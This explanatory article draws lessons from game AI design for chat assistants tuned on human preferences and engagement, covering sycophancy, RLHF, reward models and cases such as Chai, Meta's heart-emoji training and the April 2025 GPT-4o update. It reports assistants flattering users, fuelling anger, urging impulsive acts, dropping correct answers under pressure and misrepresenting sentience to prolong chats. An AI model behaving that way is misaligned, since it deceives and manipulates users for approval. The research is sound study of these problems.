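# Lessons from game AI for systems optimized to feel rewarding to users

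## What game AI is for, and why chat assistants resemble it

Game AI is the software that controls characters, opponents and events in a video game to create an experience for the player. It determines when a guard notices an intruder, how closely a rival car follows and how many enemies come through the next door. Game developers judge it by the player's experience, whereas engineers who build AI for other purposes usually judge it by how often it gets a task right, such as finding a tumour in a scan or a short route for a delivery van.

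Conversational AI is now judged in a similar way. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are general-purpose systems that people use for information, advice and work, and developers train them partly on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. Companies also sell companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some companies tune these products to encourage long conversations and frequent visits. Game designers have decades of practice at pleasing people through software, and critics have long objected to the manipulation this allows. Both the methods and the objections are relevant to conversational AI, although people rely on it for advice in ways they do not rely on a game.

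### Playing to win and playing for the player

In *What is Game AI?* (2013), the programmer Kevin Dill starts from a common definition of artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act to maximize their chances of success. He calls this academic AI. Game AI, he says, exists to appear intelligent and give the player a particular experience, and he compares it to cartoon animation. Audiences believe in Wile E. Coyote even though he spends much of his time doing the opposite of maximizing his chances of catching the Road Runner.

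The textbook *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) similarly distinguishes playing to win from playing for experience. AlphaGo, which beat champion Go players, is an example of the first, and Ellie, the player's companion in *The Last of Us*, is an example of the second. AlphaGo is not game AI in Dill's sense, because nobody built it to make the game enjoyable for its opponents. Working designers describe their job much as Dill does. Participants in the study *Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools* (2021) treated the player's experience as the main measure of success, and they described deliberately making behaviour imperfect to improve that experience.

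Game designers choose an experience for the player and use AI to create it. A horror game should frighten the player, while other games build suspense, tell a story or make the player feel powerful. A game can therefore succeed while its player is tense, scared or losing. Many people call the goal "fun", but Dill thinks this is a poor definition, partly because nobody can say exactly what fun is and partly because many games aim at something else.

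Dill also describes success from the studio's side, as players wanting to spend time with the game and then buying the expansion packs and sequels. He treats this as the result of a compelling experience. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review of research on how much people enjoy human and computer opponents, instead makes engagement part of the goal, describing the ultimate goal of game AI as raising "player enjoyment and engagement". The difference matters because a designer who treats time spent as a sign of a good game, rather than as the goal, has a reason to distrust it when it rises for some other cause.

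Soren Johnson, lead designer and AI programmer of the strategy game *Civilization IV*, drew a related distinction in a 2008 conference talk called "Playing to Lose". Before the talk, Johnson (2008) explained that a developer can think of the AI as the player's opponent or as an extension of the game's design. He called the first "good" AI, which plays to win, and the second "fun" AI, which plays to be beaten, ideally by someone who has played well enough to feel that they earned it. He also asked whether designers want the AI to win at all.

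Action games show the fun approach most clearly. In an email exchange that Johnson published as *AI and Designers Discussion*, Alex Hutchinson, a creative director at the publisher EA, described an argument with his engineers. They wanted enemy soldiers to act intelligently by staying behind cover, never exposing themselves, and sprinting to a new position when the player outflanked them. Hutchinson wanted an outflanked soldier to react with shock and then stand there to be shot, because he said the player stops having fun if the soldier gets away.

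*Civilization* fits less neatly. The player builds an empire against rival civilizations, which the computer runs with roughly the same cities, armies and treaties that the player has. Johnson calls games of this type symmetrical. In an asymmetrical game such as *Super Mario Bros.*, the enemies are obstacles, and the designer can make them as easy or hard as the game needs. A symmetrical game becomes dull when the opponent is weak. In *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, Johnson (2010) borrowed the critic Tom Chick's account of how this happens. Chick disliked *Empire: Total War* at first, grew fond of it as he learned its systems, and lost interest once he had mastered them and saw how badly the computer played. One fault was that the AI could not launch a proper invasion by sea. A player who knows this can leave the coast undefended, and is then exploiting a flaw in the program instead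 of fighting a war.

So *Civilization* needs some good AI, but Johnson did not want too much of it. A human playing to win will betray an ally as soon as it helps, and he was "painfully aware" that players did not want the computer to do this. That is one reason he places the series somewhere between the two extremes in his introduction to a recording of *Playing to Lose*. The case also shows that a design that pleases someone for an evening may not please them for a year. A beginner may enjoy an opponent that gives in easily but find it boring fifty games later, and a test on beginners would never reveal this.

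### Sycophancy and engagement optimization

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. An assistant is sycophantic if it calls a weak business plan brilliant, or if it hears one side of a quarrel and assures the angry user that the other person was entirely at fault. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) classifies sycophancy by whether the system goes along with factual claims, the user's evaluations or the user's feelings. It also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, which is output with no basis in fact or in the available data. A sycophantic answer can be completely accurate and still mislead through what it leaves out. Human flatterers want something, whereas an assistant's flattery comes from its training data and the objectives its developers chose.

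Researchers agree more on the general idea of sycophancy than on how to measure it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false statements, endorsement of what users had done in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they had framed a request for advice. Rates also depend heavily on the subject. In findings quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Anthropic saw sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and singled out both subjects as exceptions. A single sycophancy rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the test counted and which subjects it covered.

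Engagement optimization means choosing a system's behaviour to raise time spent, messages sent, return visits or spending. It is a commercial target, and a company can pursue it with a puzzle game as easily as with a chatbot. The usual measure is retention, the share of users who come back over a stated period. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on chatbots, gives the standard formula, R(k) = S(k)/N, where N is the number of people in a group of new users and S(k) is how many of them use the product on day k. If 1,000 people start on a Monday and 300 use the product the following Monday, seven-day retention is 30%. Some analysts use a window instead of a single day. *Rapid Prediction of Player Retention in Free-to-Play Mobile Games* (2016) counts players as retained if they play at least one round between 7 and 14 days after installing the game.

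Churn is the share of users who leave over a stated period. It is hard to measure because people who tire of a free game rarely say so. *Churn Prediction in Mobile Social Games* (2017) defines it by a prolonged period of inactivity, the length of which someone has to choose. *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning* (2019) adds purchase churn, for paying players who stop spending. It also explains that studios care so much about churn because many free games depend on in-game purchases, and winning a new player typically costs far more than keeping an old one.

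Sycophancy and optimization for engagement can each occur without the other. They may be linked in particular products, but the link has to be shown each time. Many of the users whose views appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believed that chatbot companies use sycophancy to optimize engagement, while others blamed a side effect of training.

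Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide evidence that more sycophancy need not mean more engagement. They gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the participant's initial leaning than one against it. The researchers then prompted a more sycophantic version, with a gap of 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already supply about as much flattery as users want, not that people dislike it. The study measured willingness to use the same chatbot for another decision, but did not track whether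 people returned over months.

Engagement can also rise for reasons other than agreement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people who had often talked to chatbots at great length, some of them exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people already inclined to talk for longer may be more likely to bring up romance. But a chatbot can express romantic interest without agreeing with the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of harmful social behaviour in AI models, accordingly scores deference and flattery separately from "engagement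 hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for.

### Training on preferences and tuning on use

Dill doubted that machine learning could do a game designer's job, because designers describe the experience they want in loose human terms. He asked how anyone would write a function that maximizes "fun" or "excitement." Developers of chat assistants got around this problem by estimating the function from what people choose instead of writing it themselves.

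The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score how much people will like a new answer, fitting the scores so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher one. Developers call it a reward model when they use it to train an assistant. The assistant writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In practice companies combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether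 users like the answer among the things its training considers.

The basic tool for tuning a product on usage data is the A/B test, in which a company assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of such tuning on the companion chatbot platform Chai. The researchers derived labels automatically from users' interactions and trained a reward model on them. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the software discarded those the reward model scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Labels of this kind don't measure whether users were glad the next day that they had stayed.

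The two procedures overlap. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta's assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, alongside the usual scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention, defined as activity between days 8 and 14 after a person's first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits may well be a sign of usefulness in most cases, but visits out of habit look the same in the data. Tracking return visits becomes engagement optimization once a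 company starts choosing the assistant's behaviour to increase them.

If developers select a system for how it makes people feel, what other traits are they selecting?

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained versions of an assistant to earn heart reactions from users. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. The version trained hardest on this signal earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, but they found that optimizing too strongly for hearts could produce a model that kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell when training included the heart signal.

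OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

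## Judging intelligence and quality by appearance

Players cannot see the code that runs a game's characters, so they judge how clever an enemy is from what happens on the screen. In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer explained which signs players go by. Both had worked on *Halo*, a science-fiction shooter from the studio Bungie in which the player fights an alliance of aliens. They opened the talk by warning the audience that they had no idea how to make enemies intelligent and could only offer tips on making them appear so.

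### The Halo playtests

Several of those tips came from playtests, in which people try an unfinished game. Bungie brought in 25 to 35 people at a time, none of whom were hardcore players or had played the game before. Designers watched them play for an hour in a lab, and the players then filled in a questionnaire. In one early session, more than half of the players asked if they could stop and go home.

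Two of these playtests differed in how tough the enemies were, and players gave quite different accounts of the AI.

| Players' answers | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |

Butcher and Griesemer summed up the lesson on their slide as "Smarter = Tougher, Tougher = Smarter". They said that players assume an easy enemy is a stupid one, and that a studio can use playtests to find the difficulty at which its AI looks smart.

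In a group of 30, 8% is two or three people and 43% is about thirteen. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but Bungie was tuning a game, and studios change many things between playtests, so we can't conclude that toughness alone made the difference. Players also thought the tougher enemies were better matched to them, and some may have rated the AI more generously because they were having a better time. Part of the higher rating may also have been deserved. An alien that dies at the first shot never gets to take cover or retreat, so people who fought the weak enemies had less behaviour to judge.

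Early versions of the enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognizing a threat, to give the player time to strike first or back out of a losing fight. Playtesters took the pause for a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. According to *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (Wu, 2007), a post on a fan site, a similar pause returned for one type of sniper in *Halo 3* and made a notoriously frustrating enemy far more enjoyable. That is only one fan's opinion, but it suggests that the first survey missed something.

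Players also failed to notice things Bungie wanted them to see. The small aliens called Grunts run away when their leader, an Elite, dies. At first nobody noticed, so the designers kept adding clues. In the finished game every Grunt runs every time, waving its hands above its head and screaming, and about half the time one of them shouts "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The speakers still guessed that fewer than a third of players realized the Grunts were running because their leader had died.

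The general reason for this exaggeration was that even a well-reasoned decision looks like a mistake or chance if players cannot tell why a character made it. Bungie therefore gave its characters postures, gestures and speech to go with their decisions. The game had 5,147 recorded lines for 12 speaking characters, and the slides describe the dialogue as "used for flavor only". The lines announced what the AI was doing but did not make it fight better.

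Bungie also designed the fights to keep players at distances where the AI looked its best. Enemies looked oblivious when the player sniped at them from far away and robotic at very close range, so the designers adjusted the weapons and the distance at which enemies woke up.

Players then imagined much of the intelligence themselves. They assumed that aliens standing near an important switch knew they were guarding it, and believed this until something proved otherwise. Bungie mostly faked such goals. Players' assumptions were less welcome in a later game, *Halo Infinite*, when they posted videos of computer-controlled opponents that seemed to be taunting them by crouching repeatedly, a familiar insult in online shooters. In GamesRadar's *343 Industries says Halo Infinite bots aren't actually teabagging you*, the developer explained that it had programmed no taunts, and that a movement bug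 occasionally made the characters squat several times in a row when they should have jumped.

### What people reward in an assistant's answers

An enemy in *Halo* only needs to seem clever for the length of a fight. A chat assistant's answer to a medical or legal question also has to be right, and the person who asked often has no way to check it. There is now a good deal of evidence about which visible features lead people to approve of an answer.

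Layout is the easiest aspect of appearance to measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Answers with more bold text tended to win. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for which models had written the answers and for other formatting such as headings and lists. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 54%. Also allowing for length and language reduced the figure from 19% to 11%. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

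Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking is the true one. They compared both rankings with tests of capability that involve no voting. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability, compared with 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking. Better models may organize their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes information about quality. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary an answer's layout while keeping its content the same. Arena.ai, another voting site, still adjusts for style, and has shown the adjusted rankings by default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026).

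Confidence is more worrying than bold text because it can hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had people judge generated answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the assertiveness also skewed their judgements of what was wrong with an answer. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

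People also rate replies higher when the replies agree with them, at least on personal subjects. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about interpersonal conflicts 0.63 points higher for quality than other replies and trusted them more.

### Accuracy and approval in the same assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for four versions of one assistant. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to affirm the user first and raise any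 concerns gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version was instructed never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline had no added instructions.

Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through published tests. One used neutral general-knowledge questions. In another, a simulated user kept challenging the assistant's answer and pushing an alternative. A third used 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side, to measure how often the assistant told both parties they were not at fault.

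| Version | Correct, neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first two columns use different sets of questions, so their values are comparable only within each column. The versions had about the same knowledge, but the more sycophantic ones abandoned correct answers far more readily. Even the ordinary assistant differed considerably from the objective one.

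In the first of two user studies, 200 people in the United States each discussed three proposals with one version of the assistant: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants recorded their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each conversation, then rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version received the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. For satisfaction and trust it averaged 3.76 and 3.73, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

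The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline on any of these measures. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that existing assistants may already flatter people about as much as they want. The version people talked to also made no detectable difference to how often they changed their minds, which happened in about 37% of discussions. People lost confidence in their opinion more often after talking to the objective version (13.9% of discussions, against 3.6% for the baseline), although the overall test for differences of this kind was borderline. People may benefit from becoming less sure of their opinions, even though they are unlikely to enjoy it.

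The second study measured people's work rather than their opinions. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their version of the assistant and revised the draft themselves. A separate AI model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had been used. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

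Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy–approval gap. The accuracy scores come from test questions, while the ratings come from conversations about policies that have no agreed right answer, so the gap does not mean that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The study also did not separate the effect of agreement from that of manner. The objective version was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so people may have rated it lower for being curt. A warm assistant that disagreed just as often might have been rated much higher, in which case developers could fix the problem by changing only the tone.

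### Feeling persuaded

People also seem to be poor judges of how much a conversation has influenced them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 452 people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the assistant to defend one side in some conversations and gave it no position in others. A control group of 164 recorded their own views without a conversation. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

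Compared with the control group, the conversations moved people's opinions 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the assistant argued for that view, and 0.38 points the other way when it argued the opposite. When the assistant had no assigned position, the conversations still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers checked a second AI model's coding against their own, then used the model to classify each conversation transcript as sycophantic or not. It classified 87% to 98% of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the condition. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, but it was strongly associated with how people felt about the conversation. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the assistant's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings 1.90 points more positive and the conversation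 1.70 points more persuasive.

The assistant argued the "too far" side badly. It addressed the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it, and it hedged and changed the subject more than in the other conditions. Participants still rated it about as persuasive, apparently in response to its consistently agreeable manner.

The finding that sycophancy did not change opinions is less certain than it sounds. Frantzi and colleagues observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. This small comparison group makes the margin of error roughly half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect of arguing that feminism has gone too far. The link between sycophancy and people's feelings is large enough to detect despite the small comparison group, but it is still a correlation.

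### Building whatever raises the rating

A designer who chooses between versions by their ratings selects for everything that raises ratings, including qualities nobody meant to reward. Suppose one change to an assistant fixes a factual error that one user in twenty would spot, and another makes every answer look better organized. The second will usually get higher ratings. After many such choices, the product is much better in ways users notice, but its accuracy has improved only where users could see the difference. Training a model directly on ratings can have the same effect, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers preliminary evidence that such training makes answers disproportionately more assertive.

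Bungie's playtests also worked this way. They led Bungie to make *Halo*'s enemies tougher, have Grunts flee with their arms in the air, and remove the reaction pause. But Bungie cared about players' impressions themselves, so a survey of those impressions measured roughly the right thing. A survey of people who have just read an answer measures their impression of it, so a developer who wants accuracy has to measure it another way.

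Ratings are still informative. The raw Compar:IA ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with measured capability, which would be unlikely if voters noticed only bold text. People can also learn to distrust an assistant when they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants argued over answers with a helpful, mixed or unhelpful assistant and received feedback as they went. Over four practice rounds, the share of disagreeing participants whom the unhelpful assistant persuaded fell from 56% to 35%. Participants rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the helpful one, and had a good idea of how often it was wrong. Yet in the final round, it still persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with it.

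## Learning what people enjoy and optimizing for it

Bungie's designers read the playtest questionnaires themselves and decided what to change in *Halo*. A program can do both jobs by learning from players' answers to predict which version of a game they will enjoy, then searching for versions with higher predicted enjoyment than any the players tried. Game researchers were building such programs by the late 2000s, and companies now train chat assistants in much the same way.

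### Predicting a player's experience

Experience-driven design means predicting how a game's content and behaviour will make a player feel, then choosing content to produce the intended feeling. *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2011) divides this work into four parts.

The program needs a model that predicts the player's experience, such as how much fun a level will be, from facts about the game and the player. Researchers can train this model on what players report, on bodily signals such as heart rate, or on how people play. But players forget or deceive themselves, questions during a game interrupt it, and sensors get in the way. Records of play are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) points out that a player who is doing very little may be planning the next quest, talking on the phone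 or bored.

The next part is a measure of content quality, which uses the model to score each candidate level. A level can be fun, frustrating and challenging at once, so someone has to decide which qualities should raise the score. The program can calculate the score from features of the level, from an artificial player's attempt at it, or from what real players do in it.

The program also needs a representation, the form in which it stores a level. A level of a game like *Super Mario Bros.* could be stored as a grid that lists the contents of every square, or as a few numbers, such as how many gaps and enemies it has. The grid can describe many more levels, so searching through them takes longer. Finally, a generator searches for content that scores highly. If there are only a few numbers to set, the generator can try every combination.

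Researchers tested the whole procedure on a copy of *Super Mario Bros.* Hundreds of people played pairs of levels that differed in the number, size and placement of the gaps, and said which was more fun, frustrating, boring and so on. The game recorded how often each person jumped, ran and shot. Neural networks learned to predict the answers from both the level and the playing style, so the generator could build a different level for each player.

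### The Bug-Smasher experiment

Yannakakis and Hallam (2009), in *Real-time Game Adaptation for Optimizing Player Satisfaction*, also asked players whether they preferred the result. Children played their game, Bug-Smasher, on a floor of 36 pressure-sensitive tiles, stamping on tiles that lit up one after another to represent bugs. The researchers could change how fast the bugs came and went and how widely they spread across the floor. Each setting had three levels, giving nine variants of the game.

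In the first experiment, 72 children aged 8 to 10 played two variants for 90 seconds each and said which was more fun. Each child also played the pair in reverse order, which gave 144 pairs of games, but equipment failures spoiled seven. A neural network then learned to give the preferred game in each pair a higher score. It used four inputs: the child's average reaction time, how much the pressure of their steps varied, how many times they stepped on a tile, and the spread of the bugs. Quick children tended to prefer bugs that appeared all over the floor, while slow children tended to prefer them closer together.

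Yannakakis and Hallam trained three networks, each on two-thirds of the data, and tested each on the remaining third. On average, the networks predicted the child's choice correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network chosen to run the game scored highest, at 90%, but its real accuracy was probably lower because the best of three results is likely to be partly luck. In *Preference Learning for Cognitive Modeling*, Yannakakis, Maragoudakis and Hallam (2009) tried their best model of this kind on a separate experiment, and it matched 67% of the children's choices.

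Yannakakis and Hallam trained their networks on complete games, but to improve a game in progress, the networks had to evaluate partial play. Their accuracy dropped to about 65% on 45-second stretches. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy and let the game adjust itself at 45, 60 and 75 seconds.

The game made these adjustments by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly changing a setting in whichever direction raises a score. The derivative ∂y/∂H is the rate at which the network's score, y, would change if the spread of the bugs, H, increased slightly. When the derivative was above 0.1, the game spread the bugs out by one level, and when it was below −0.1, the game brought them closer together. In between, the game picked a direction at random. Speed was not one of the network's inputs, so the game adjusted it indirectly. For instance, it sped up if the network's score would rise with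 more steps and quicker reactions. A derivative gives the right direction for a small change but not how far to go, so a change of a whole level could overshoot.

Another 24 children then played both the adaptive game and a static version with average settings. Of the 50 comparisons, 18 favored the adaptive game, 12 favored the static game and 20 were ties. Yannakakis and Hallam put the probability of such a result by chance at 10%. Excluding ties, the probability of 18 or more wins out of 30 is 18%, and 10% is the probability of 19 or more. The experiment did not establish a preference for the adaptive game, but it was too small to rule one out.

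The network's score was much more favorable, and on its own would have made the experiment look like a clear success. The two games scored about the same in 13 of the 50 pairs, and the adaptive game scored higher in 28 of the other 37. Adaptation tended to raise the score regardless of which game the child had preferred.

The score was still somewhat related to what the children felt. Of the adaptive games that children rejected in favor of the static game, 83% included at least one adjustment that lowered the score, compared with 33% of the adaptive games they preferred. The model was good enough to be useful, but raising its score did not always please a child.

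### Racetracks designed by reinforcement learning

Later researchers gave the generator more freedom. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that designs tracks for a rally-driving game. A human designer specifies how the player's excitement should change over the race, for example by rising steadily, or by rising, falling and rising again. The program assembles straights, bends, loops and bridges to match that pattern, learning by trial and error which additions earn a higher reward.

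The closer a track's predicted excitement curve is to the designer's, the higher the reward. The predictions draw on data from more than 100 people who had previously played games and recorded how excited they felt from moment to moment. For each new track, a simulated driver completes three laps. Every three seconds, the program finds the most similar moments in the human recordings and predicts whether excitement is rising or falling.

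When asked for a steady rise, the program produced tracks on which predicted excitement moved the right way 88% of the time, compared with 72% for random tracks. But no people drove these tracks. The human recordings all came from a single track, and the simulated driver accelerated constantly, even into sharp turns. Tracks meant to excite had more loops and bridges, which made this driver more likely to crash, and Barthet and colleagues suggest that the crashes may have added to the predicted excitement. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to people. Bug-Smasher supports this caution, because its difference between score and enjoyment only showed up when children played.

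### From choices to scores

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a number, but a program needs numbers to optimize. The usual way to get them for chat assistants is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score r and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two options have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose an option that is one point ahead 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

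Yannakakis and colleagues compared four alternatives to Bradley-Terry on the Bug-Smasher data. Neural networks produced by artificial evolution were the most accurate, at 82%. The program started with 1,000 random networks, favoured those that scored the children's preferred games higher, and combined and mutated them over many generations. This method searches for networks that rank games correctly, whereas Bradley-Terry also tries to estimate how often people would choose one game over another.

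Apart from that, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the same three stages.

| Stage | Bug-Smasher | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collect choices | Children say which of two games was more fun | People say which of two answers is better |
| Fit a model | A neural network scores games | A reward model scores answers |
| Optimize | The game changes its settings to raise the score | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely |

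The last stage is much more powerful for an assistant than for Bug-Smasher, which could only choose among nine variants the researchers had designed. An assistant can write almost anything, including kinds of answer that nobody compared when the developers collected their data. If the reward model scores some of these too highly, training can teach the assistant to produce them.

### How a small bonus for flattery grows

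Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 10% of its answers before preference training, and raters are nearly indifferent to flattery. When two answers are otherwise equally good, they choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, flattery then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to an answer's score.

Developers usually train the assistant to raise its score while penalizing it for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which

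new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where β is the strength of the optimization. A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. In the example, the odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(0.2β).

| Optimization strength (β) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |

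If raters choose flattery 55% of the time, training on their choices can therefore produce an assistant that flatters in 86% of its answers. Each rater's preference is slight, but training applies it to every answer and compounds it.

Developers can get a similar effect without retraining the assistant by having it draft several answers and sending only the one with the highest score. The companion platform Chai used a reward model to filter drafts this way. If the drafts differ only in flattery, any bonus for flattery, however small, is enough for a flattering draft to win. When each draft has a 10% chance of being flattering, the user gets a flattering answer 34% of the time with four drafts and 81% of the time with 16.

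Real answers also differ in other ways, such as correctness, which can reverse the result. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, which makes correctness worth about 0.85 points. If every flattering answer is wrong and every plain one is right, a flattering answer scores 0.65 points lower overall. Training at strength 5 would then cut the share of flattering answers from 10% to 0.4%. Optimization therefore reduces flattery if raters notice its drawbacks, and otherwise increases it.

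### What reward models favour

The bonus in the example is about the size researchers have found in real data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a formula like Bradley-Terry to estimate how much each feature affected which answer people preferred.

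No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers were also more likely to win. The formula predicted 71% of choices in new data, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data, so the 23 features probably captured most of what such a model could learn.

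Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. When they used the preference model to pick the best of many drafts, the chosen answers were less truthful than when they added a request from the user for truthful answers. The preference model could apparently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, but without the request it did not always score the truthful ones highest.

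Shapira and colleagues tested newer, publicly available reward models more directly. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made the final answer more likely to agree with the error. On the other questions, it made agreement less likely.

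This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues saw changes in both directions. A reward model can favour corrections on most questions and still make an assistant more sycophantic on a large minority. Reward models also differ greatly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often several of them switched from the right answer to a wrong one that the user had suggested, and found rates on grade-school mathematics questions from 25% for one model to 87% for another.

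### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

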